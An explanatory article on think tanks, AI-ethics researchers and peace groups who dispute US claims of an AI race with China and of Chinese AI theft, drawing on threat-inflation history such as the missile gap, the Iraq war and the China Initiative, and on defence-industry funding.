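# Restraint-oriented and anti-militarist critics of China AI threat narratives

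## Who the critics are and which claims they dispute

Many American officials, technology executives and defence specialists describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race that either the United States or China must win. Many also believe that Chinese companies keep up by stealing American technology. A loose collection of foreign-policy think tanks, AI ethics researchers and peace groups disputes these warnings. These critics argue that the warnings exaggerate the danger from China and serve arms makers, AI companies and politicians who want bigger military budgets. The best known are the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank in Washington, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

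Race framing describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side must win. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fear of losing that contest to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Theft framing describes Chinese progress as largely the product of stolen American technology. Two congressional hearings in April 2026 used this framing in their titles. Chan (2026) wrote *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* for the House hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and Toner delivered *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) at the Senate hearing, "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation".

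The claims that China is racing and that it steals are separate, though the same event can be used to support both. The first depends on what China's government and companies are trying to build, and the second on how they go about it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took it as proof that the race was very competitive. Sacks also said, according to Just Security, that there was substantial evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

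The critics generally complain of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Some add that AI has undergone securitisation, meaning that people have come to treat it as a matter of national survival that justifies exceptional measures. Much of the critics' case is also an argument from interest, which means doubting a claim because the people who make it gain if others believe it. Such an argument is a good reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. It can also be made against the critics, who have donors and convictions of their own.

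### What people mean by theft

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Like any trained model, it consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the maker's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access, which lets customers send questions and receive answers. Some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so nobody needs to steal them.

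Training a frontier model also takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. The US government uses export controls to limit what Nvidia may sell to China. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia made less powerful so that it could be sold in China under those controls.

The word "theft" covers at least four different acts.

| Act | What happens | Does anyone break in? |
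|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Someone takes the file of numbers that makes up a secret model and can then run it | Yes, unless an insider carries the file out |
| Insiders taking trade secrets | An employee leaves with confidential code, designs or methods | No, the employee already has access |
| Distillation | A developer puts a great many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers | No, though it may use false accounts |
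| Chip smuggling | A buyer gets restricted chips into China in breach of export controls | No, the buyer pays for the chips |

Copying weights is the only one of these that normally involves a break-in. Distillation, now the centre of the dispute, needs access to a model's answers but not to its weights. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, it said, according to CyberScoop, that they had used fraudulent accounts and proxy services, which hide a user's location.

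Even those who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models don't treat all distillation as theft. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a statement in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended "legitimate" distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. The administration objects to copying another company's model secretly and on a large scale.

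The Institute for Law & AI considers distillation, as the American companies describe it, very unlikely to support a successful trade-secret claim under current law. Distillation does often break the terms of service that a user accepts, but the institute points out that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every such breach. "Theft" is therefore more of a moral or political description here than a legal one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability for the American AI industry, and that judgement could still be right whatever a court decided.

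Chip smuggling fits the word "steal" worst of all, because the seller gets paid and loses nothing. It breaks American trade law, and any harm comes from what the buyer then trains. Someone who says that China steals American AI may have strong evidence for one of these acts and almost none for another, so it's worth asking which act they mean.

### Three families of critics

The first group of critics belongs to the foreign-policy school of restraint, which wants fewer US military commitments and considers war and overreach greater dangers than most rivals. The Quincy Institute's founders promised a foreign policy centred on "military restraint and diplomatic engagement" in *Transpartisan Foreign Policy Think Tank and Action Tank Launches in DC*. The institute is named after John Quincy Adams, whose line about not going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy" appears on its website. It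 publishes most of its writing for a general audience in its magazine, Responsible Statecraft.

AI Now took up the subject of China through its work on American regulation, where its researchers kept hearing that any check on American technology companies would help Beijing. In 2021 Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak launched an essay series for the institute about American narratives on Chinese technology, and described those narratives as often Sinophobic, nationalistic and self-contradictory. They also wanted both Chinese and American actors to answer for their rights violations, and had little patience for arguments over whose abuses are worse.

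Peace and anti-militarist groups make up the remaining family. Anti-militarists oppose military spending, arms makers' influence and military solutions on moral or political grounds. CODEPINK, an American peace group, runs a campaign called "China is Not Our Enemy", whose coordinator, Megan Russell, has written on the technology race. Brown University's Costs of War project takes a more academic approach. In its paper *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, González (2024) traces the spread of military contracting from the Washington area to California's technology companies. The Union of Concerned Scientists fits less neatly into this family. It mostly objects that rivalry leads to war, and it helps run talks between scientists, activists and lawmakers from the United States, Japan and South Korea and scientists and analysts from China.

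These groups see China differently. Russell, in CounterPunch's *Tech Race, Resource Wars, and the Cost of Militarization* (2026), denies that China is a military threat and points to a navy that stays close to its own shores. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, by contrast, describes a Communist Party that uses AI as one more tool to govern every aspect of its citizens' lives, but he still wants cooperation with it.

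### The AI-safety writers who also oppose racing

Another set of writers, easily confused with these families, criticizes the race with China because of the danger of AI itself. They fear that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it, and that a race makes this more likely. One example is *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. It criticized a congressional commission that had asked for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, and complained that the commission had no plan for controlling the result. Transformer, whose main funder is a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks, also belongs in this group.

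*AI's False Gods*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the state of the industry, argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful. If AI is that powerful, the argument goes, the United States must keep it out of Chinese hands, which leads to an arms race and ever tighter export controls. Transformer's own history of the Biden administration's chip controls partly supports this argument. It includes officials who had come from research on existential risk, and think tanks that Transformer's main funder also funded. But while worry about AGI has led some people to try to win the race, it has led others to oppose it.

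The camps overlap in places. In 2024 Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, ran *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The article draws on an interview with Shakeel Hashim, now Transformer's editor, and describes the decline of OpenAI's safety team with regret. It closes with an appeal to heed the experts who say the risks from AI are real, an ending that would be unlikely from anyone at AI Now.

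### Three claims that critics run together

Three claims appear in this literature, often within a page of each other: that there is no race, that there is a race and it does harm, and that the allegations of theft are exaggerated or self-serving. Different people make these claims, and each needs separate evidence.

The most direct denial that a race exists comes from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group outside the three families. Its *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026), part of a campaign against new data centres, says "We aren't racing China." It argues that American companies want AGI while Chinese ones want robots and useful products, and that competitors with different goals aren't in a race. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, makes nearly the same case more carefully. Kulacki's main source is an unnamed expert from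 a leading Chinese university, who told a meeting in Tokyo that interest in AGI exists in China but drives neither Party policy nor most private investment. Kulacki grants that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI.

Transformer offers better evidence because it examines the policy documents. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. This evidence supports a narrower claim than "there is no race", namely that the Chinese state was not, on the public record of spring 2026, running a crash programme to build AGI. Obsolete makes a still narrower claim, that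 the congressional commission's report of almost 800 pages contained no evidence for a member's statement to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The newsletter expressly declined to say that the statement was false.

Another argument against the idea of an AI race is that the competition has no end. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare note that the space race had a clear moment of victory, a flag on the Moon, and that AI has no equivalent. Analysts with no attachment to restraint or anti-militarism are also uneasy with the metaphor. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) holds that it obscures the differences between the two countries' strategies. Countries can still be rivals without a finish line, competing year after year for customers, engineers and military advantage, and most people who say "race" could restate their worry in those terms.

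Most of the critics proper accept that some sort of race exists but object to its effects. The Responsible Statecraft article compares it to the nuclear arms race, except that companies rather than governments set the pace, and warns that competing on speed leaves no time to ask whether the race itself is the danger. Russell argues that the technology race drives militarisation and exists only because Washington chooses to treat China as a rival rather than a partner. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2023 of the "so-called" race, in quotation marks, but by 2025 it was describing an "AI arms race 2.0", meaning the subsidies, public investment and export controls that governments adopt in the race's name, which exist whether or not China is racing.

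Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, suggest how the denial and the complaint might both be right. They compared how officials and online publics in the two countries talked about DeepSeek, and they describe a circle in which claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. For example, American chip controls led to the weaker H800, a Chinese company did well with it, and the company's success became an argument for more controls. If this is correct, the race began as a way of talking and is now partly real, and each year of spending makes it harder to defend the unqualified claim that there is no race.

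A different set of critics disputes the claim about theft. When Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026, the quickest reply was that American companies had built their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI push for action against foreign copying while defending their own mass collection of data as fair use. From China, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as a threat to national security. Neither comes from a restraint think tank, an AI ethics institute or a peace group. Within those three families, Russell comes closest to the subject in protesting the visa revocations, questioning and deportations that Chinese scholars have faced in the United States. This argument concerns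 the harm that suspicion does and does not settle how much technology anyone has taken.

The critics' published work mostly attacks race framing. Neither the Responsible Statecraft article nor AI Now's account of the "arms race 2.0" discusses theft, partly because both appeared before distillation became a leading charge in 2026. But Food & Water Watch published its article in July 2026, five months after Anthropic's accusations, and took the speed of Chinese progress as a sign that China can build models nearly as fast as American companies without making AGI its main aim. The article doesn't consider distillation, the obvious rival explanation for that speed.

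A good argument that China isn't racing the United States on AI doesn't refute the claim that Chinese companies steal American AI technology. Obsolete reprints a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern passes on a report from Shanghai and Beijing that nobody there was racing, because people felt sure that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. CNAS also sees China as a follower, and fears that distillation will help it become "an even faster follower". If Chinese companies are content to come second, there is, if anything, more reason to expect them to copy whoever comes first.

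## The threat inflation argument and its historical precedents

Accusations of threat inflation are older than the argument about AI. Political scientists developed much of the theory to explain the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The precedent that critics now apply to China is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Both episodes show how people in power, or people seeking it, can persuade a democracy of a danger that doesn't exist. But American intelligence has also missed real dangers, including a Soviet atomic bomb that spies had helped to build.

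### A theory from the Iraq war

Many political scientists had thought that democracies are fairly well protected against exaggerated threats. In what they call the marketplace of ideas, officials must defend their claims in public, where journalists, experts and opposition politicians can challenge them, and voters have good reason to listen because they will bear the burdens of a war. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why this protection failed before the Iraq war. The Bush administration had told the public that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, was cooperating with al-Qaeda, was close to getting nuclear weapons and already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of this proved true, and the information needed to refute nearly all of it existed before the war. An intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded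 that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons unprovoked. The administration published part of the estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one of them, State Department analysts denied that the aluminium tubes central to the nuclear case were for nuclear use.

Kaufmann gives five reasons for the failure. The administration changed the question from whether it could contain Iraq within its region to whether it could deter a direct attack on Americans. It controlled which intelligence became public. The president's word carried more weight than that of independent analysts, however good their evidence. The press, outside experts and the opposition party failed to challenge the administration. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and not one questioned the claims about Hussein's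 intentions or the nuclear threat. Finally, the attacks of September 11 had left the country frightened. Only that last reason was specific to the time, so Kaufmann saw no reason to be confident that the failure wouldn't happen again.

Other scholars emphasize different causes. The 2009 volume that Thrall edited with Jane Cramer compares four competing kinds of explanation: domestic politics, psychology, realism (how states respond to each other's power), and constructivism (shared ideas about who counts as an enemy). A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues on economic grounds that the costs of an expansive foreign policy are spread thinly across everyone, while the benefits go to a few groups, which therefore have a strong incentive to keep talking about threats.

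Securitisation, an idea that a group of scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, differs from threat inflation because governments can securitise a real danger. Evidence that American officials have securitised AI therefore doesn't by itself show that they have exaggerated the danger.

Together, these theories describe a sequence. Somebody sees an ambiguous sign, such as a satellite launch or a surprisingly good Chinese model. People with information that others can't check give it the worst plausible reading. Few politicians challenge them, because doubting a foreign threat makes a politician look soft. Policy follows, and people cite the policy, or the rival's reaction to it, as proof that the threat was real.

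A real danger could produce much the same sequence, so the sequence is only weak evidence of inflation. Kaufmann's definition is more useful. It treats a claim as inflated if it goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, given how ambiguous the evidence is. Kaufmann also counts three habits as inflation: repeatedly assuming the worst on unrelated questions, holding reassuring intelligence to a higher standard than alarming intelligence, and arguing in circles. Bush administration officials argued in a circle when they cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of the intentions.

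The test for threat inflation is to compare a claim with the evidence available when it was made. Whether a forecast came true doesn't show whether it was reasonable, because outcomes depend partly on luck. The test is harder to apply to AI than to Iraq because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies with a stake in the answer, and disinterested experts are scarce.

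### Counting missiles

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials had to guess how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) it would soon have. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA at first expected 100 by 1960, while the Air Force expected 500. A later joint forecast by the intelligence agencies, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, started lower but climbed steeply. The table compares its numbers for missiles on launchers with later evidence.

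| Date | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 2 by the end of the year |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1964 | At least 350 | 880 | 205–235 |

The figure of two comes from the Arms Control Association. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number during the controversy as four. This fits a later American estimate in the State Department records that the first type of Soviet ICBM never had more than four launchers. The 1964 figure comes from the same estimate.

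Nobody had seen 140 missiles; the agencies had estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build partly by working out how many its planners would need for various purposes. Politicians then compared the number the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that it was getting its first estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do. Earlier figures had covered only what it could do in theory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that the number hardly mattered so long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

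Most of the agencies do better on Kaufmann's test than their reputation suggests. Their forecast of Soviet missile numbers for 1961 was at least 35 times too high, but they had little evidence, saw no sign of a crash programme and thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 missiles by then. This looks more like error than threat inflation, at least until April 1960, when an intelligence working group concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site.

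The Air Force's estimates of Soviet ICBMs were worse. Its estimate for 1961 was within the range that the other agencies gave, but its estimate for 1964 was more than double their minimum. The difference came mostly from its belief that Soviet leaders must be trying to achieve "decisive military superiority" because ICBMs offered a chance of it, which comes close to circular reasoning. The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, though the Arms Control Association thinks its motives are hard to establish.

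John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials said in open and closed hearings. He told television viewers that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. Day rejects the common story that nobody had told Kennedy otherwise. In September 1961, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, a new estimate cut the count of Soviet missiles from 140–200 to 10–25, which was still too high. The United States had about forty ICBMs by then, as the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg recalled in a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). (Ellsberg remembered the 1961 estimate as four Soviet missiles, but that seems to be the later count.) A paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. The agency had a reputation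 to protect, but the argument is reasonable, since nobody had to campaign on the highest figures.

Short accounts of the missile gap tend to stop in 1961. The Soviet force then grew from four launchers to more than 200 in about three years. A warning in 1960 of a large Soviet missile force would have been badly wrong about the date and size but right about the direction. The American build-up also continued after Washington knew it was ahead, as noted in a Progressive Hub article that applies the same analogy to a Chinese missile test. We can't tell from the numbers how far one build-up drove the other. Still, a hawk in 1964 could have cited the new Soviet missiles as proof of the original warning, which is the last step in the sequence.

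### From missiles to models

In the autumn of 2026, the missile gap came up in a debate over whether the United States could safely slow AI development. Thiessen (2026) argued in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. Less than three weeks later, Vagle (2026) argued in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that those who say pacing American development would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. Vagle is a Stanford law student, according to Just Security, which published the article.

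Thiessen had already explained why the Cold War might be a poor guide. The United States could have caught up with a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of them, but a lead in AI might be permanent, because better AI helps to build better AI. Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defence technology company with a commercial interest in the argument.

If Brose is right, falling behind would do more harm now than in 1960, and that could justify acting on weaker evidence. But it would not show that China is about to pull ahead. By the same logic, an American lead would grow by itself unless the United States slowed down or China kept copying American models, so anyone who accepts the argument should worry at least as much about theft as about the pace of American development.

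The analogy also has a weakness that hurts Vagle's side. The missile gap belief lasted because the Soviet Union could hide how few missiles it had. Anyone can test the many Chinese models with open weights, so it would be hard to greatly overestimate or underestimate them for long. Military systems, stocks of smuggled chips and unreleased models are more like the missiles of 1960, since outsiders can only estimate them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. The missile gap is also a nuclear analogy, though one that doves prefer.

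Liu and Widder's study of DeepSeek looks more closely at how people interpret ambiguous evidence. The US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, all wrote about the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used. American officials saw the chips as a sign of gaps in the export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet presented the same chips as proof that a blockade had failed, and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users talked mainly about Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen sharply, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's value in a day. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software.

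R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. American officials concluded that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres faster, though one might have expected R1's efficiency to weaken the case for ever larger ones.

The study shows how readily people fit a new fact into a story they already believe, and the official story in each country is hard to refute. If a weak Chinese model proves that export controls work, and a strong one proves that they need tightening, then no result can count against the controls. This is Kaufmann's circular logic, which a supporter of controls can avoid by stating in advance what would count as failure. But the study examined how people argued, so it can't establish whether restricted chips were leaking into China. The Reddit and Zhihu users were also mostly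 technology enthusiasts, whose views may not match those of the public in either country.

For *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks searched two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war" and reviewed the 62 relevant publications that had appeared by 2024, along with selected government and think-tank documents. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 Wired article. The literature offers reasonable grounds for treating AI as a security matter, since most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles, and the American and Chinese armed forces are both investing in AI. A smaller group of writers accepts that some of the security concerns are genuine but objects to the "cold war" framing.

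The critics in this literature make the familiar charges of exaggeration and self-interest, and also argue that the framing damages research cooperation and regulation. However, their evidence of exaggeration is dated. All 62 publications in the review predate R1, including one that counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. The balance of opinion in the review is also weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because a search for "AI cold war" will mostly find work by people with strong opinions about the phrase.

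He and Heeks also report the complaint that the framing feeds racialised sentiment. Kerry McInerney made this case at length in a 2024 paper on "yellow techno-peril", connecting talk of an AI arms race with the old fear of a "yellow peril" from Asia and the idea of a clash of civilisations. If McInerney is right, prejudice helps explain why thin evidence about China convinces so many people. That would be a reason to ask for better evidence, but it is not evidence of how good Chinese models are.

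### The bomb that came early

In July 1948 CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman an estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The text, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, describes mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

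The theft was also real. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, and intelligence analysts didn't yet know how deeply. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The bomb came almost four years before the date the analysts thought most probable. Even without spying, it would have come about two or three years before that date, so the analysts had underestimated Soviet scientists as well as missing the spies.

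At a closed congressional hearing that October, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviet Union could have found the best method "without a little assistance". Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Both had a point, though the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs a few months later proved only Johnson's. People now have a similar argument about Chinese AI, and evidence that a company has copied American models doesn't show that its engineers couldn't have succeeded without copying.

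CIA agents had learned that the Soviet zone of Germany was producing distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates of the Soviet bomb programme didn't take this into account. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how that office had isolated itself from virtually the whole defence and foreign policy establishment. The resulting estimate badly understated the threat, and no arms maker or ambitious politician had to distort anything for that to happen.

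The mistake mattered because, according to historical work Burr cites, the bomb made Stalin more confident and readier to back North Korea's invasion of the South. The bomb also helped prompt NSC 68, a US government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Soon after the test, the Air Force then overestimated the threat, crediting the Soviet Union with the ability to deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States when, Burr notes, it was still years from producing bombs in quantity.

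### The China Initiative

A more recent precedent is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft, and closed in February 2022. The department never published a complete list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled its own in December 2021 and counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage.

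Prosecutors increasingly pursued academics who had failed to declare Chinese positions or funding. Many of these cases collapsed. In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

The conviction rate makes the programme look a little worse than it was, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Its successes included the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in November 2021 of trying to steal aviation secrets from American companies. The evidence at the time supported the claim that China's government was stealing American technology. Officials inflated the threat when they grouped undeclared grants with espionage. People arguing about AI could stretch the word "theft" in the same way.

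Each side in the argument about AI can therefore find a precedent to suit it. Critics can cite 1960 and 2003, hawks can cite 1949, and both can draw on the China Initiative. Scholars studied Iraq so closely because the warnings there had failed, which is one reason these cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be false. They do suggest questions to ask about any warning or reassurance about China: who holds the evidence, whether a number describes what China could do or what it probably will do, and what result would count against the claim.

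Better evidence ended the earlier arguments. In 1949 filters on an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test, and in 1961 new intelligence lowered the American estimate of Soviet missiles. For AI, comparable evidence would come from tests of Chinese models, counts of chips in Chinese data centres, and the records that American companies keep of suspicious accounts. Outsiders can easily check the model tests, but they can check the chip counts only with difficulty and the company records hardly at all.

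## The argument that defence and AI companies profit from fear of China

The critics attribute exaggerated warnings mostly to money. In their account, a company that sells to the military, or a think tank it helps fund, warns that China is pulling ahead. Officials adopt the warning, Congress and the Pentagon fund a response, and some of that money goes to the company. The company can then afford more lobbyists and think-tank donations, and the process repeats.

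Critics can easily show that some companies both warn about China and sell to the Pentagon, because the companies publish their warnings under their own names and many of their contracts are public. Evidence that the warnings led to the contracts is much harder to find, and critics rely mostly on timing, plus a few cases in which documents show who asked for what.

### People who warn and also sell

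The Intercept made a version of this argument in 2019. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, had just called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. Peter Thiel, an investor in Anduril and a co-founder of the military software company Palantir, had said that Chinese spies had already compromised Google's AI work. His remark was an early example of framing the Chinese threat as theft, and it was about Google, a competitor. After employee protests, Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Palantir and Anduril were among the companies that continued the work.

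The warnings have since become longer and more urgent. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published a 4,000-word manifesto in which he said the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and proposed faster military buying and less regulation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) traces the argument from the manifesto to a book Sankar co-wrote that year. The book describes the present danger as the worst since the Cold War and raises the possibility that a third world war has already begun.

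Warnings from think tanks are harder to connect to money. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, used annual reports and donor lists to add up gifts to 50 prominent American think tanks from the 100 largest defence companies and nine other contractors. It found at least $34.7 million from 2019 to 2023, using the lower figure whenever a think tank gave only a range. The Atlantic Council received the most, $10.2 million, followed by CNAS with $6.6 million. Eighteen of the 50 disclosed almost nothing about their donors, so the real total is probably higher.

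The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) announced an update that extended the count to 75 think tanks and found that contractors gave them $7 million in 2024, including $1.42 million to CNAS. CNAS has called distillation a strategic vulnerability, so its readers have some reason to know about the donations. CNAS publishes its donors, and Quincy gives it four stars out of five for transparency.

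Freeman and Cleveland-Stout wrote in their original study that none of the data implied causation. Donors may choose researchers who already agree with them. The announcement of the update was less careful. It suggested that the donations might explain why so many think tanks had backed the American war on Iran, although a list of donors can't show what a think tank would have said without the money.

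Interviews provide better evidence that funding changes what think tanks say. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, whose research the Quincy study summarizes, spoke to dozens of current and former think-tank staff and to grant managers. One grant manager said that recipients know they might lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". A former analyst described the work as "a kind of propaganda". The research concerned nuclear weapons policy, but it's reasonable to guess that people who write about Chinese AI feel the same pressure. A better test would be whether a think tank's views change when the money stops. The Heritage Foundation told Quincy that it had decided to refuse defence industry donations. If its position on China stayed the same afterwards, that would count against the idea that donations had produced that position.

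### How a warning becomes policy

Advisory commissions are one way companies can influence officials. In 2024 the US Commission on National Defense Strategy, an independent body set up by Congress, reported that the country faced its most serious threats since 1945 and needed a bigger military budget. The Quincy Institute's *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks?* (2025) points out that some of the commission's members had connections to defence contractors or to think tanks that contractors fund. These connections establish a conflict of interest, but the commissioners might have written the same report without them.

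Another route is employment. Michael Kratsios, who condemned "large-scale, covert" distillation on behalf of the Trump administration, used to be an executive at Scale AI, which does AI work for the military. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, invests in defence technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon's newly created Defense Policy Board included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs Anduril. People also move the other way. The Quincy Institute's *Profits of War* cites a New York Times investigation that found at least 50 former Pentagon officials had joined military-related venture capital or private equity firms between 2019 and 2023.

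The clearest case of officials doing what companies had asked is the Pentagon's use of "other transaction" agreements, which let it skip most standard contracting rules. In 2023 Palantir's Sankar urged the Senate to encourage them, and in 2025 Andreessen's firm promoted them. A directive that year from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made them a preferred way to buy software. Their number had already grown from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon purchasing and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption.

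Even here, the Pentagon started the process, not the companies. In 2016 a Pentagon procurement specialist, Lauren Dailey, noticed that a new law allowed such agreements to lead straight from a prototype to full production. Dailey worked for a Silicon Valley office that Ash Carter, President Obama's defence secretary, had announced in a speech at Stanford the year before. Carter had gone there to win back technology companies that had lost interest in military work. His deputy, Robert Work, had developed a strategy for using AI and automation to offset Chinese and Russian technological progress. So the Pentagon was worried about Chinese technology before most of today's AI contractors were selling it anything, and it went looking for companies to help.

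In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator programme in a speech to a defence industry association, promising large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons to counter China's military. Michael Brenes and William Hartung, in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, stress that Hicks was promoting the weapons to the contractors who would profit from building them. But a government that wants weapons has to talk to the people who make them, whether or not it has exaggerated the threat.

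### Where the money goes

The sums involved differ enormously in size.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with private companies | $2.4 trillion | 2020–24 |
| Share of those contracts going to the five largest contractors | $771 billion | 2020–24 |
| Venture capital invested in defence technology | $49 billion | 2025 |
| Pentagon funds earmarked for nine notable AI contractors | More than $5.8 billion | Last full fiscal year before July 2026 |
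| Contractors' donations to 50 think tanks | At least $34.7 million | 2019–23 |
| Defence lobbying by the nine AI contractors | $7.7 million, up from $650,000 a decade earlier | Latest figure |

The contract totals come from *Profits of War*, by Hartung and Stephen Semler, and the figures for venture capital and the nine AI contractors come from the Bulletin. Venture capital figures need some caution. Brenes and Hartung found newspaper estimates for earlier years ranging from $6 billion a year to $125 billion over four years, presumably because the newspapers differed in what they counted as defence.

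Hartung and Semler argue that contractors' revenues stayed high after the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 largely because the military turned its attention to China. The timing fits, but the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which they also mention, could explain the revenues too. By their own figures, contractors received 52 per cent of Pentagon spending in the 2000s, 53 per cent in the 2010s and 54 per cent from 2020 to 2024, so their share was about the same whether the main enemy was terrorism or China. A critic could take this as a sign that the arms industry will always find a threat to justify its budget. It also suggests that the industry doesn't need fear of China in particular, which makes it harder to attribute the warnings about Chinese AI to the industry's need for money.

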